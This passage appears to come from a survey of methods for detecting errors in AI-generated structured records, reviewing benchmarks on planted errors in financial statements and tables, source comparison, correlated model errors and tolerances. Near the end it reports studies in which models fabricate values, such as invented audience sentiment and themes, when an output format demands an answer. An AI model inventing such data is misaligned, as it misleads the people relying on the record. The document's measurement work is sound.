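| DeepSeek R1 | 95.3 | 100 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| Seven other models | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nine of the fourteen runs flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both caught all 62 errors, so their recall was equal, but GPT-4.1 also flagged 41 of the 43 clean statements, while Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none.

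Gemma, Qwen and the two Llama models flagged statements with an arithmetic error at about the same rate as clean ones. Qwen flagged 75.0% of the statements with an arithmetic error and 74.4% of the clean ones, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged the clean statements slightly more often. With only 16 arithmetic errors, the exact differences mean little, but there is no sign that these four models could detect such errors. Gemma, Maverick and Qwen did flag cross-statement errors much more often than clean statements. The likely explanation, as for the program, is that both copies of a linked figure are usually on the page, while the parts of a total often aren't.

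Panda reviewed GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms. In 39 of them, the model had done the arithmetic correctly and found a real but harmless discrepancy, so a calculator would not have helped. For Amazon, it subtracted tax from income before tax, got $60.9 billion, and reported a conflict with the stated net income of $77.7 billion. Income from partly owned companies and other omitted items made up the difference.

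The checklist partly explains the false alarms. It included a check that cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets, which is false for any company with other current assets. It effectively gave the models several of the rules that had ruined the 30-rule program. Panda wrote a second prompt warning that lines may be missing, but has not reported results for it. The prompt can't be the only cause, since Claude Sonnet 4 had the same checklist and MiniMax M2.5 flagged every clean statement even without a checklist. Still, the false alarms are probably better evidence about the danger of incomplete rules than about the models' ability to add.

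False alarms also matter more in practice than in this test, where 59% of the statements contain an error. Suppose that only 10 in 1,000 do. A checker with GPT-4.1's rates would flag all 10, along with about 944 correct statements. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on the 43 correct statements, but with so few, the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate runs up to 8.2%. At that rate, it would raise about 81 false alarms per 1,000 statements while catching at most 10 real errors.

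### Rounding and tolerance

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect recall was partly an artefact of how Panda planted the errors. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. The model's explanations sometimes mentioned these decimals. When Panda rounded the planted figures to the precision of the statement, recall fell from 100% to 79.0% (49 of the 62 errors), still with no false alarms. Qwen's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%.

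A type check would catch a decimal among whole numbers, just as it would catch 11.3 crates at a depot. So roughly 21 points of this model's original score depended on the form of the number, and 79.0% is a better estimate of its ability to detect a wrong quantity. The rounded test covered only a few of the fourteen models, so it doesn't show how the rest would compare.

Rounding also causes trouble for the rules themselves. Suppose that four lines are each worth $1.4 million, so that their total is $5.6 million. A statement in whole millions prints 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and a program that adds up the lines gets 4. Nothing is wrong, but the sum is off by 2, which is more than the one unit that Panda's prompt told the models to ignore. In general each of *k* lines can be off by up to half a unit, and so can the total, so a correct statement can show a discrepancy of up to

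(*k* + 1)/2 units.

A rule with a tighter tolerance will sometimes reject correct work. Panda's 15 rules raised no false alarms even at 0.01%, but only because the clean statements were built to satisfy them exactly. Some figures that companies had not reported were even derived from the equations. Records that a model fills in from rounded sources would not fit the rules so exactly.

A looser tolerance, by contrast, misses more errors. Panda reports that the program's recall fell from 52.8% at a tolerance of 0.01% to 38.6% at 1%, 21.5% at 5% and 3.7% at 20%. An error can be large relative to its own line but small relative to the total. If inventory makes up a tenth of a total, a 20% error in inventory changes the total by only 2%, which is within a 5% tolerance.

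This suggests setting the tolerance from the rounding instead of picking a percentage. Ten lines in whole millions justify a tolerance of $5.5 million, whereas a 5% tolerance on a total the size of Cisco's $35.0 billion would allow $1.75 billion. The tighter tolerance can still miss an error of up to twice its size if the rounding offsets it, but that is small by comparison. Where the cells hold exact counts, no tolerance is needed. At the depots, a 5% tolerance on the total of 250 would have missed the error that put B at 100 crates instead of 110.

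### Accounts checked against transactions

The checkers in FinVerBench receive only the statements. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also gives its models a list of transactions, so its benchmark, AuditBench, tests source checks. The benchmark starts from 371 financial statements of large American companies. GPT-4 wrote transactions to match each statement, then planted four types of error: a deleted row, a changed number, an added row and a row moved to the wrong category. This produced 1,484 statements with one type of error and 371 with several.

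Deleting a row, adding a row or changing a number breaks a sum inside the statement if the totals stay as they were, but moving a row can leave every sum correct. In the example that the researchers gave GPT-4 to imitate, Apple's receivables of $29,508 million move from current to non-current assets. Current assets fall from $143,566 million to $114,058 million, non-current assets rise from $209,017 million to $238,525 million, and the total is still $352,583 million. Because every sum is still correct, only someone who knows that customers normally pay within a year could see the mistake.

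The paper gives only averages over all four error types, so it doesn't show whether models detect the moved rows less often than the broken sums. Both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored 100% at judging whether a statement contained an error, but that figure deserves little weight because the published prompt tells the model that its input "will be an incorrect financial statement". With a single error, GPT-4 named the right type in 89.9% of cases and the right row in 73.7%. With several errors, these fell to 75.2% and 58.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo found the right row in 41.8% of cases with a single error and 34.9% with several. Even with the transactions at hand, the models clearly didn't find it easy to locate the row containing an error, though both are old and current ones would presumably do better.

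### Tables with missing and impossible values

In a third line of work, researchers plant errors in ordinary data tables and ask a question whose answer depends on handling them. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write programs that add one of five kinds of flaw to tables about subjects such as taxi rides, film budgets and medical examinations. Four are usually visible in one cell: a missing value, a placeholder such as 9999, an extreme value such as a resting heart rate of 220, and inconsistent formatting such as "22 pounds" in a column of plain numbers. The fifth, which they call inconsistent logic, breaks a relation between cells, such as when a ride ends before it starts or a body mass index doesn't match the height and weight beside it.

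In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (October 2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues used these tables to study how models find errors. They asked Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini to list every row with an error that could affect the answer, and counted a trial as a success only if the list was complete. GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 43.9% of trials when the faulty rows were near the beginning of the table, and in 60.6% when the same rows were moved near the end. The other two models improved by about 12 points each. Spreading the faulty rows apart instead of keeping them together lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 points.

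Row order makes no difference to a program that checks each row against a fixed rule, which is a good reason to leave such checks to code wherever someone can write the rule down. When the models could inspect the table with Python, position and spacing had smaller effects, and the confidence intervals no longer excluded zero.

The study reports final answers, but not discovery, separately for each kind of flaw. Using four versions of a procedure, Qwen Plus correctly answered 17 to 28 of the 53 questions on tables with inconsistent logic, compared with 46 to 49 of 53 on clean tables. Scores were lowest for inconsistent logic in three versions and for placeholder values in the other. In FinVerBench, however, the program caught every planted break between statements. A broken relation therefore seems easy to catch for a checker that has the rule and hard for a model that has to think of the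 rule itself, although a wrong answer may also mean that the model found the error and handled it badly.

Models had great difficulty handling errors even when they were told where the errors were. Zhang and colleagues gave models some tables in which every relevant error was marked and others in which reviewers had corrected the errors. With Python available, the models answered correctly 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points more often on the corrected tables. Marking the errors brought only small, uncertain gains over leaving the tables unchanged. Developers whose software tells a model which cell failed a check should therefore not assume that the model will fix it correctly.

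Pooling several readings of a table finds more errors but also flags more rows that are fine. A single reading by Qwen Plus found all the relevant rows in 45.5% of tables, and pooling five readings, each with the rows in a different order, raised this to 78.7%. On 13 tables where no error affected the answer, a single reading reported at least one row 64.6% of the time, and the pooled readings did so 76.9% of the time. Counting only rows that at least two readings reported lowered the pooled figures to 68.8% and 69.2% respectively. Thirteen tables are too few for precise rates, but the number of readings that must agree works much like a tolerance, trading missed errors against false alarms.

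### The same wrong number, planted and copied

FinVerBench defines an error as a violated constraint. Its recall figures therefore cover only errors that some rule could in principle expose, and the abridged statements hide many of those. Reviewers of the data tables similarly counted an error only if they could verify it from the table itself, so a plausible but miscopied taxi fare would not have qualified. AuditBench is the exception because its moved rows can leave every sum unchanged.

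A model can carry its own error into later rows, whereas an error planted in a finished record stays in one cell. Changing any one of the 16 cells in the finished depot record makes that row's total differ from the other three, so the constant-total check catches every such error, a recall of 100%. The same check missed the miscopied 210 because the model had carried it into all four rows. If an experimenter plants 210 in the opening row after the record is complete, the later rows stay at 250 and the check catches the error.

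Planting an error in a single cell tends to make internal checks look more effective than they are. Panda makes a related point about fraud, where people often change several figures together to keep the accounts plausible. A fairer test of state records would change a value before the model or program computes the rows that depend on it, so that the error carries into those rows.

Suppose a share *s* of a model's real errors break a rule the checker can apply, and the checker catches a share *d* of those. It then catches *sd* of all the errors, apart from any it flags by luck. Experiments with planted errors estimate *d*. If *d* is 79%, the checker catches about 71% of all the errors when *s* is 90%, but about 16% when *s* is 20%. Estimating *s* requires a sample of the errors that models make on their own and a source to compare them with (see "Comparing records with their sources").

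## Comparing records with their sources

To learn how often models miscopy or omit values in ordinary work, researchers have to compare what a model wrote with its source, value by value. They need a correct reading of the source and a rule for when two values count as the same, and both affect the results.

### Valid records with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models fill in a record from a document. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to return JSON that fitted the schema. The sources were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, 209 PDF pages and 115 meeting transcripts. The models received the PDF pages as text too, so the scores don't cover mistakes in reading images or recognising speech. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever the provider allowed it.

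One classification has five types of failure. A response may be invalid JSON, or valid JSON that breaks the schema. It may contain a wrong value, leave out a field, or give the right value as the wrong type, such as the text "42" for the number 42. A program can catch most of these failures using only the schema, but it can't catch a wrong value of the right type.

The benchmark has seven metrics. One tests whether the response fits the schema, and three compare its fields and types with the expected ones. The main metric, value accuracy, is the share of values that exactly match a reference answer. Another gives partial credit for shared words, and the strictest counts only records that match the reference completely.

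Singh and colleagues report that models with more than 97% schema compliance still got 17–31% of values wrong. But in their results for the Wikipedia texts, the sixteen models above 97% got between 17.0% and 24.6% wrong. The 31% figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B, which complied with the schema in only 85.8% of its responses.

The scoring also marks every value wrong when a response breaks the schema. Dividing value accuracy by compliance roughly removes this effect, after which GPT-OSS-20B's score is typical. The table gives percentages for five of the models on the Wikipedia texts, with the fourth and last columns calculated from the published scores.

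| Model | Records that fit the schema | Values wrong | Values wrong in records that fit | Records entirely right | Imperfect records that fail the schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 17.0 | 14.6 | 52.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.97 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 48.6 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4 | 19.1 | 17.8 | 45.9 | 3.0 |
| Schematron-8B | 99.0 | 24.6 | 23.8 | 38.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8 | 30.7 | 19.2 | 37.6 | 22.8 |

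The last column estimates the share of flawed records that a schema check exposes, which is less than one in a thousand for GPT-5.4. This is roughly *sd* in the notation used above for planted errors, but for schema checks alone and counted in records. Schema checks help less as models learn the format better. Singh and colleagues did not test totals or other invariants, so their results don't show how many flawed records those checks would expose.

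Exact matching understates the models' accuracy. A model gets no credit if it writes "United States" where the reference has "American", drops the prefix "ISBN:" from a book number, or lists the right items in a different order. One sample schema requires a free-text field called "reasoning", which two careful people would rarely word identically. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scores 88.7% instead of 82.5%. The reference answers also had errors in about 3% of the records that the researchers sampled. One of the ranked models comes from the researchers' own company. But even if half of GPT-5.4's imperfect records contained only harmless rewordings, the schema check would expose only about one flawed record in 850.

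Some mismatches are clearly mistakes. In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target market as 15 to 35 years old, and a model wrote "25 to 35", an error that no check on form could catch.

The best value accuracy was 67.2% on the PDF pages and 23.7% on the meetings. The 23.7% is a poor measure of how often models misread a transcript, because the meeting transcripts are about eight times as long as the Wikipedia texts and the questions ask for things such as key decisions and tasks, which people can word in many ways. In a small experiment on the meetings, the provider's software forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to follow the schema. Compliance rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, and value accuracy rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. Among the records that fitted the schema, though, accuracy rose only from about 27.6% to 28.2%, so enforcing the schema produced more valid records but hardly improved the values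 in them.

### Wrong cells and missing rows

*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasoning that models write when they answer questions about a table in the prompt. It counts two kinds of data referencing error. In an incorrect citation, the model gives a value that doesn't match the table, because it used the wrong row or column, misquoted the cell or made the value up. In an omission, the model leaves out part of the table that it needed, such as one row when it should list them all.

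The table below gives percentages for WikiTQ, the same set of table questions that appeared above in connection with Chain-of-Table.

| Model | Right answers | Responses with a referencing error | Of these, final answer still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.4 | 5.71 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 14.04 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to be accurate | 77.5 | 12.50 | 48.3 |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.1 | 19.29 | 35.1 |
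| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.8 | 35.52 | 33.0 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5 | 46.04 | 26.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.7 | 46.48 | 30.7 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and have between 1.7 and 20 billion parameters by the paper's count, so they are well below the 2026 frontier, though comparing them is still useful. The models in the top four rows have nearly the same share of right answers, but their rates of referencing errors range from 5.71% to 19.29%. Table-R1-Zero-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra training on table questions. That training raised its share of right answers from 43.3% to 76.1%, but its rate of referencing errors went from 17.6% to 19.3%, so training that rewards correct answers evidently doesn't teach a model to copy more accurately.

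Telling Qwen3-8B to use only the table, and to make sure every value matched it, had little effect. The table's format mattered somewhat, with errors in 17.5% of responses for a comma-separated table and 14.0% for JSON. On FinQA, a set of questions about company reports, the model made referencing errors in 33.6% of responses.

Many of these errors don't affect the final answer. Qwen3-8B once misread a score of 0.714 as 0.704, but it still got the right result because it only had to decide whether 0.763 was higher. On SciTab, where the answer is always true or false, 65.6% of responses with a referencing error ended in the right answer, compared with 13.4% on TableBench. Grading only final answers would miss the errors in these responses. Missing them matters more in a state record than in a single response, because the wrong 0.704 stays in its cell and a later step may compare it with a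 closer number.

Models also tend to repeat a referencing error once they have made it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B counts the first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It lists only 19 rows and gets 16 first places instead of 17. It rechecks three times, numbering the rows from one and then from zero, and repeats the omission each time. Because it also gives the table's length as 19 rows, a completeness check that used the model's own row count would pass. One line of code that counted the rows in the source would expose the omission.

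The rates come from a model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which compared each response with the table and also received the correct final answer. Three researchers reviewed 100 of its judgements and found 92.67% of them right on average. That is accurate enough to establish that Llama 4 Scout makes many more referencing errors than Qwen3-8B. The 5.71% rate for gpt-oss-20b is less certain, because false alarms in a few per cent of responses could account for much of it.

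### Newer models

More recent models find values well but sometimes match them to the wrong experimental details. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven models on papers about how strongly a muscle protein binds calcium. Each model had to report seven items per measurement, including the species, the temperature, the protein preparation and the binding strength. GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of the items right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%. On the binding values alone, GPT-5.5 reached 99.5%. The models were less reliable at matching each value to its preparation and conditions, and results differed sharply between papers. On one paper, Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%, so an average accuracy above 90% is weak evidence that a model read any particular paper correctly.

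Correct numbers entered in the wrong places are especially hard to detect from totals. Suppose a model swaps the opening stocks of depots B and C, writing 50 for B and 80 for C. The rows become 120/50/80/0, 90/80/80/0, 90/72/88/0 and 90/72/73/15. Replay passes, and every row matches a stated total of 250, a check that would have caught the miscopied 210. Rereading the source or checking each depot against its own control figure would expose the swap.

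On short, clean texts, the best models make almost no mistakes. In *FormBharo* (2026), a study of a voice agent that fills in forms in rural India, GPT-5.5 extracted 99.79% of the answers correctly from reference transcripts. With automatic transcripts of the same speech, the best result was 98.94%, and one weaker model, GLM-5.1, lost 35 points with one of the transcription systems. A model can faithfully copy a number that the transcription system misheard, and this error would show up only when the record is compared with the recording instead of the transcript.

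Harder sources give lower scores. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) reports a best median accuracy of 89%, for GPT-5.4 on 49 handwritten patient forms. That figure includes fields the model correctly left empty, which inflates it. On tables in page images, *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 a similarity score of 92.17 out of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol 82.87 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.08. These scores combine layout and content, so they aren't error rates, but they suggest that even strong models are still likely to get some cells wrong when they turn a page into a table.

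### Making the model name the cell

One remedy is to have the model record where each value came from. Yang and colleagues mention earlier systems that trained models to tag each table value they used with its column name. If the tag also identifies the row, a program can look up that cell and compare it with what the model wrote, so this part of the source check doesn't need a second reader.

The lookup would catch the 0.704, because the cell holds 0.714. In another of the paper's examples, a model asked about an actor's award gives the name of the organisation that presented it. The lookup would catch this mistake if the model named the "Award" column as its source, because that cell holds "Best Supporting Actress". If the model named the "Organization" column, the answer would pass, because it matches that cell. The program can test whether the model copied the cell correctly, but not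 whether it chose the right cell.

The comparison also doesn't catch omissions, since a model writes no citation for a row it has overlooked. The program could list every uncited source row, but it would have to identify which rows the question requires, which is often the hard part. With a prose source, the model can quote the sentence instead of naming a cell, and the program can search for the quotation. If the record has 210 beside the quotation "A holds 120 crates", the mismatch is easy to find. Yang and colleagues give no figures for how many errors such tags prevent. They note that the earlier systems needed training data with the relevant cells already marked, which makes the method harder to apply to new kinds of table.

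### Critics that read the record and the source

A critic is a model that reads a record or a response together with its source and reports whether they match. It can in principle catch errors that no internal check can, including wrong columns and missing rows. Its weakness is that it sees the first model's answer while it reads the source.

Yang and colleagues describe a medal table in which the Soviet Union has 7 golds, printed with asterisks around the number, and 3 silvers. The first model listed 7 silvers and wrote that it was taking the asterisked figure to mean 7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judging without the correct final answer, accepted this explanation and marked the figure as matching the silver column. Once it had the correct answer, it checked the table again and found the 3. The judge's 92.67% accuracy applies only when it is given the correct answer, which nobody has in ordinary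 use.

The researchers therefore trained a small critic, based on Qwen3-4B, that works without the answer. Training raised its F1 score from 69.51% to 78.16%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged segments that contain an error) with recall (the share of faulty segments that are flagged), and is high only if both are. Half the segments in the test set were faulty, so a critic that flagged every segment would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. The untrained model was barely better than that, and the trained one is useful but far from dependable.

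As with the checkers of company accounts, false alarms make up a larger share of the trained critic's flags when errors are rare. If its precision and recall on the balanced set are both 78%, and only one segment in ten is faulty, about 72% of its flags are false alarms (198 of the 276 flags per 1,000 segments).

That would waste a human reviewer's time, but it does little harm if software responds to a flag by asking the model to rewrite the segment. Yang and colleagues allowed up to eight attempts per segment. On WikiTQ, this lowered the rate of referencing errors from 14.04% to 10.08% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.04% to 30.59% for Distill-Qwen-7B, and raised their accuracy by 1.1 and 4.5 percentage points. About two thirds or more of the faulty responses remained. Still, fresh attempts often succeed, which suggests that many of these errors are slips. This fits the cycling example, since a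 model that starts again from the table may avoid an omission it would tend to repeat when rechecking its own list.

Taking the majority answer from several fresh readings can improve accuracy without any critic. On WikiTQ questions where some of eight responses had a referencing error and others did not, Qwen3-8B's responses were right 64.6% of the time on average, and the majority answer was right 70.8% of the time. Keeping only the responses with the fewest errors, as judged by the Claude model that had the correct answers, gave 70.4%. For Llama 4 Scout, this filtering gave 69.9%, compared with 64.1% for the majority answer. Combining the two methods worked best for both models.

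Yang and colleagues also trained a version of the small critic on errors they planted by swapping values between rows or columns, or by deleting a row, much as the experiments in the previous section did. This critic improved on responses from the same model or the same set of questions as its training data, but got worse on financial tables and on responses from Llama 4 Scout. The researchers suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the planted errors, which is another reason not to assume that planted and natural errors are alike.

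### What double entry does for human data

Clinical researchers have compared records with sources for decades. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled the error rates reported in 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008.

| Method | Share of fields wrong | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A person finds the values in medical records | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% |
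| Software scans a form | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% |
| One person types in a form | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% |
| Two people type in the form and a third settles differences | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% |

Error rates differ much less between single and double entry than between copying values from a form and finding them in medical records. A form has each value in a labelled box, but someone working from medical records has to decide which of several blood pressures to use for the study, and the error rate is more than 20 times as high. A model that fills a state record from a document is mostly finding values, so the low error rates of double entry don't carry over to it.

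The table also doesn't prove that a second typist halves the errors. Few of the papers compared methods under controlled conditions, the studies counted errors in different ways, and Garza and colleagues warn that teams with good results were probably more likely to publish them. Error rates can be low even when records are compared with the original source. Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham (2008), in *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture*, found 14.3 errors per 10,000 fields between the source and the database. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a much higher estimate of about 30% for one person extracting data from journal articles, but that estimate counted any small discrepancy as an error.

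If two typists each get 0.29% of fields wrong, independently of each other, both will be wrong on the same field about 8 times per million, far below the pooled double-entry error rate of 0.14%, or 1,400 per million. Some of the gap must come from differences between the studies, and some from wrong decisions by the third person. But typists also share causes of error, such as an illegible digit, and comparing their entries doesn't reveal a mistake they both made.

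For the same reason, Garza and colleagues insist that agreement is not a measure of accuracy. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* confuses the two. At four research sites, double entry initially found differences in 0.02% to 2.12% of variables. Staff corrected these differences, and the paper reports a final data entry error rate of 0%. That rate counts only disagreements between the two entries, so it misses fields where both typists entered the same wrong value.

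### Is a second model an independent reader?

A second model can do the second typist's job. It extracts the values without seeing the first model's record, and a program compares the two records. Because the second model doesn't see the first answer, it can't be swayed by it, unlike the judge of the medal table. How much this helps depends on *q*, the probability that the second model makes the same mistake when the first is wrong.

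Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro independently extract 48 fields from each of eight studies of knee surgery. Of the 384 fields, both models got 315 fully right. GPT-5.2 fell short on 56 fields, with a wrong or incomplete value, and Gemini 3 Pro on 58. If their failures were independent, both would fall short on about

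56 × 58 / 384 ≈ 8 fields.

They did so on 45. The paper's abstract states that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but its breakdown gives 339 (88.3%).

The two models gave the same response in 342 fields, so at least 27 of their shared responses were wrong or incomplete. That is nearly half of the 56 fields that GPT-5.2 got wrong or left incomplete, so *q* was probably around 0.5 in this test. It may be lower for plain numbers, because many of the shared failures were incomplete answers, such as a mean without its range, and both models had the same instructions. A reviewer who checked only disagreements would still have missed about half of GPT-5.2's faulty fields.

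Larger groups of models have the same problem. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Sonar Pro on 22 variables from 91 papers about AI in brain imaging. All four agreed on 910 of 1,994 items. Of these shared answers, 129 (14.2%) did not exactly match the experts' reference, and 43 (4.7%) still differed after reviewers allowed for differences in wording. Judged by meaning, each model alone was wrong on 17% to 20% of items. If the models' errors were independent, all four would be wrong together on only about 2 of the 1,994 items, and they would rarely give the same wrong answer. The 43 shared wrong answers are therefore strong evidence that the models' errors are correlated. In an older result reported in the review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*,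 GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were right 94% of the time when they agreed, so about 6% of their shared answers were wrong.

When the models agreed, they were right much more often about simple variables. By exact match, unanimous answers were right for 96.6% of items in the simplest group, 73.2% in the middle group and 38.1% in the most complex one, though the last figure is based on only 21 items. Sanlier and colleagues also report that the models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Part of that difference is an artefact of the experts' labels having a different format for some variables.

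Language models also share errors outside medical papers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies, so choosing a strong second model from another provider doesn't guarantee an independent reading. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the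 time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the problem for copied numbers. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, while a model can misread 120 in many ways. If two models each make a random slip, they will rarely write the same wrong number. The danger is greater when something in the source makes a particular mistake likely, such as a misleading column heading, last year's figure beside this year's, or a badly scanned digit, because both models may then make the same mistake. A wrong number in a shared transcript has a similar effect, since both models would copy it accurately.

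Designers can make the readings less alike by giving the second reader the original page image when the first had a text version, or by giving it the rows in a different order, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described above. The second reader can also be a person. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found 92.4% agreement between that older model and human reviewers, and an error rate of 5.2% for the model. Those figures don't measure how often the person and the model made the same mistake, which determines how useful it is to pair them.

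When models disagree, at least one of them is usually right. In Sanlier and colleagues' study, all four models gave different answers on 345 items, and on 96.2% of these at least one answer matched the experts' in meaning. A reviewer with the paper at hand could often settle such an item by choosing among the four answers. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, even though their majority vote did badly.

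Agreement calls for more caution. Sanlier and colleagues simulated a policy of accepting answers automatically only when all four models agreed and the variable was in the simplest group. It covered 26.3% of the items, and 3.4% of the accepted answers did not exactly match the reference. Accepting every unanimous answer raised coverage to 45.6% and the mismatch rate to 14.2%. For a state record, the first policy would accept a plainly stated opening stock when several readers agree on it, while a person would still check anything that required interpretation, such as whether "a tenth of its stock" refers to the opening or the current figure.

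## What happens when the format requires a value

Comparing records with their sources shows how often the records are wrong, but not whether the format caused the errors. A model that invents a stock figure for depot C might have invented one in prose too. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same document and question several times and changing only the format of the answer.

### Questions that have no answer

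*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) ran such a test on thirteen models, using documents that don't contain the answer. One set has 40 social media posts, each with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people are reacting, so any specific claim about their opinions is a fabricated value.

The models answered in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a JSON record in which every field accepted an escape value ("insufficient_evidence" or null), meaning that the source gives no answer. The third had no escape value and required the model to choose a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative reaction. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained a fabrication.

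| Model | Prose | JSON with an escape value | JSON with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

The clearest case is GPT-5.5, which fabricated in one of 40 prose answers, in none when the format offered an escape value, and in all 40 when the format required a value. In one answer it described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Its prose answers show that it could recognise the lack of evidence, so the format must have caused the difference.

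Most of the other results are weaker evidence that format has an effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and eight of the nine open models (those whose weights anyone can download) fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so a format could raise their rates by at most 18 percentage points. Gemma 4 e4B is the only open model with a large increase, from 65% to 100%. Usman's claim that "the form itself causes hallucination" is true of GPT-5.5, but most of these models invented opinions whatever the format.

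The closed list contains no honest entry, so any model that fills it in fabricates by definition. This makes the 100% figures less surprising, and it means the last column mostly measures whether a model will break the format instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly, even though it had fabricated in more than half of its ordinary prose answers. Claude Opus 4.8 broke the format in 39 of 53 trials.

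A program that expects JSON fails on such a refusal, so someone notices the problem. But GPT-5.5's invented sentiment passes both the type check and the completeness check. GPT-5.5 with an escape value was the only combination in the table that never fabricated a value or broke the format.

### Closed lists and text fields

The second set of documents contains 20 customer support tickets. Each lists details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but states that nobody transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials in the three formats. For this set, Usman also scored each field separately. When values were required, the model had to choose the customer's sentiment from a closed list, and it invented one in all 20 trials. In one case it entered "frustrated" for a ticket with high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3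 trials. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field.

A model can write a disclaimer in a text field, but most cells in a state record accept only a number or an item from a closed list. Requiring a whole number for C's opening stock lets a program test the cell, but it also stops the model from writing that the source gives no figure. But in a text field, "No quote available" is a valid string, so a program that counts the tickets with a quotation would also count a ticket with that entry.

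The three Claude models never fabricated on the tickets in any format, even though Sonnet 4.6 had fabricated in 90% of the trials on posts with required values. Usman suggests that training may have taught the models not to invent one person's words, without covering claims about a crowd. The ticket format also requires an exact quotation, which makes fabrication more obvious. Good behaviour on one type of document is weak evidence of good behaviour on another. GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly when they had the transcript, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

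In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. When the format required a value, the same instruction had no effect on four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. It did stop Phi-4 from fabricating, and that model entered null in every field. These figures come from only ten trials per model.

### When models use an escape value

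An escape value is a simple remedy, but many of the models rarely used it. Usman writes that all nine open models ignored it, which is nearly right for eight of them. The exception is Gemma 4 26B, which fabricated in 60% of trials with an escape value, compared with 88% in prose.

A further test ran five open models with enforced decoding, in which the software blocks every token that would break the schema, so the model can't refuse in prose. Without an escape value, the models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials, and with one they fabricated in every trial. In about 200 trials, none used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, while two used it a total of 12 times for the level of controversy. Usman concludes that the models noticed the option and declined to use it where it mattered, but 12 uses by two models are weak evidence for that. The five models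 had also fabricated in nearly every trial before enforcement, so enforcement had little room to raise the rate. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 would have been more informative to test, because enforcement would have blocked their refusals, but the test didn't include them.

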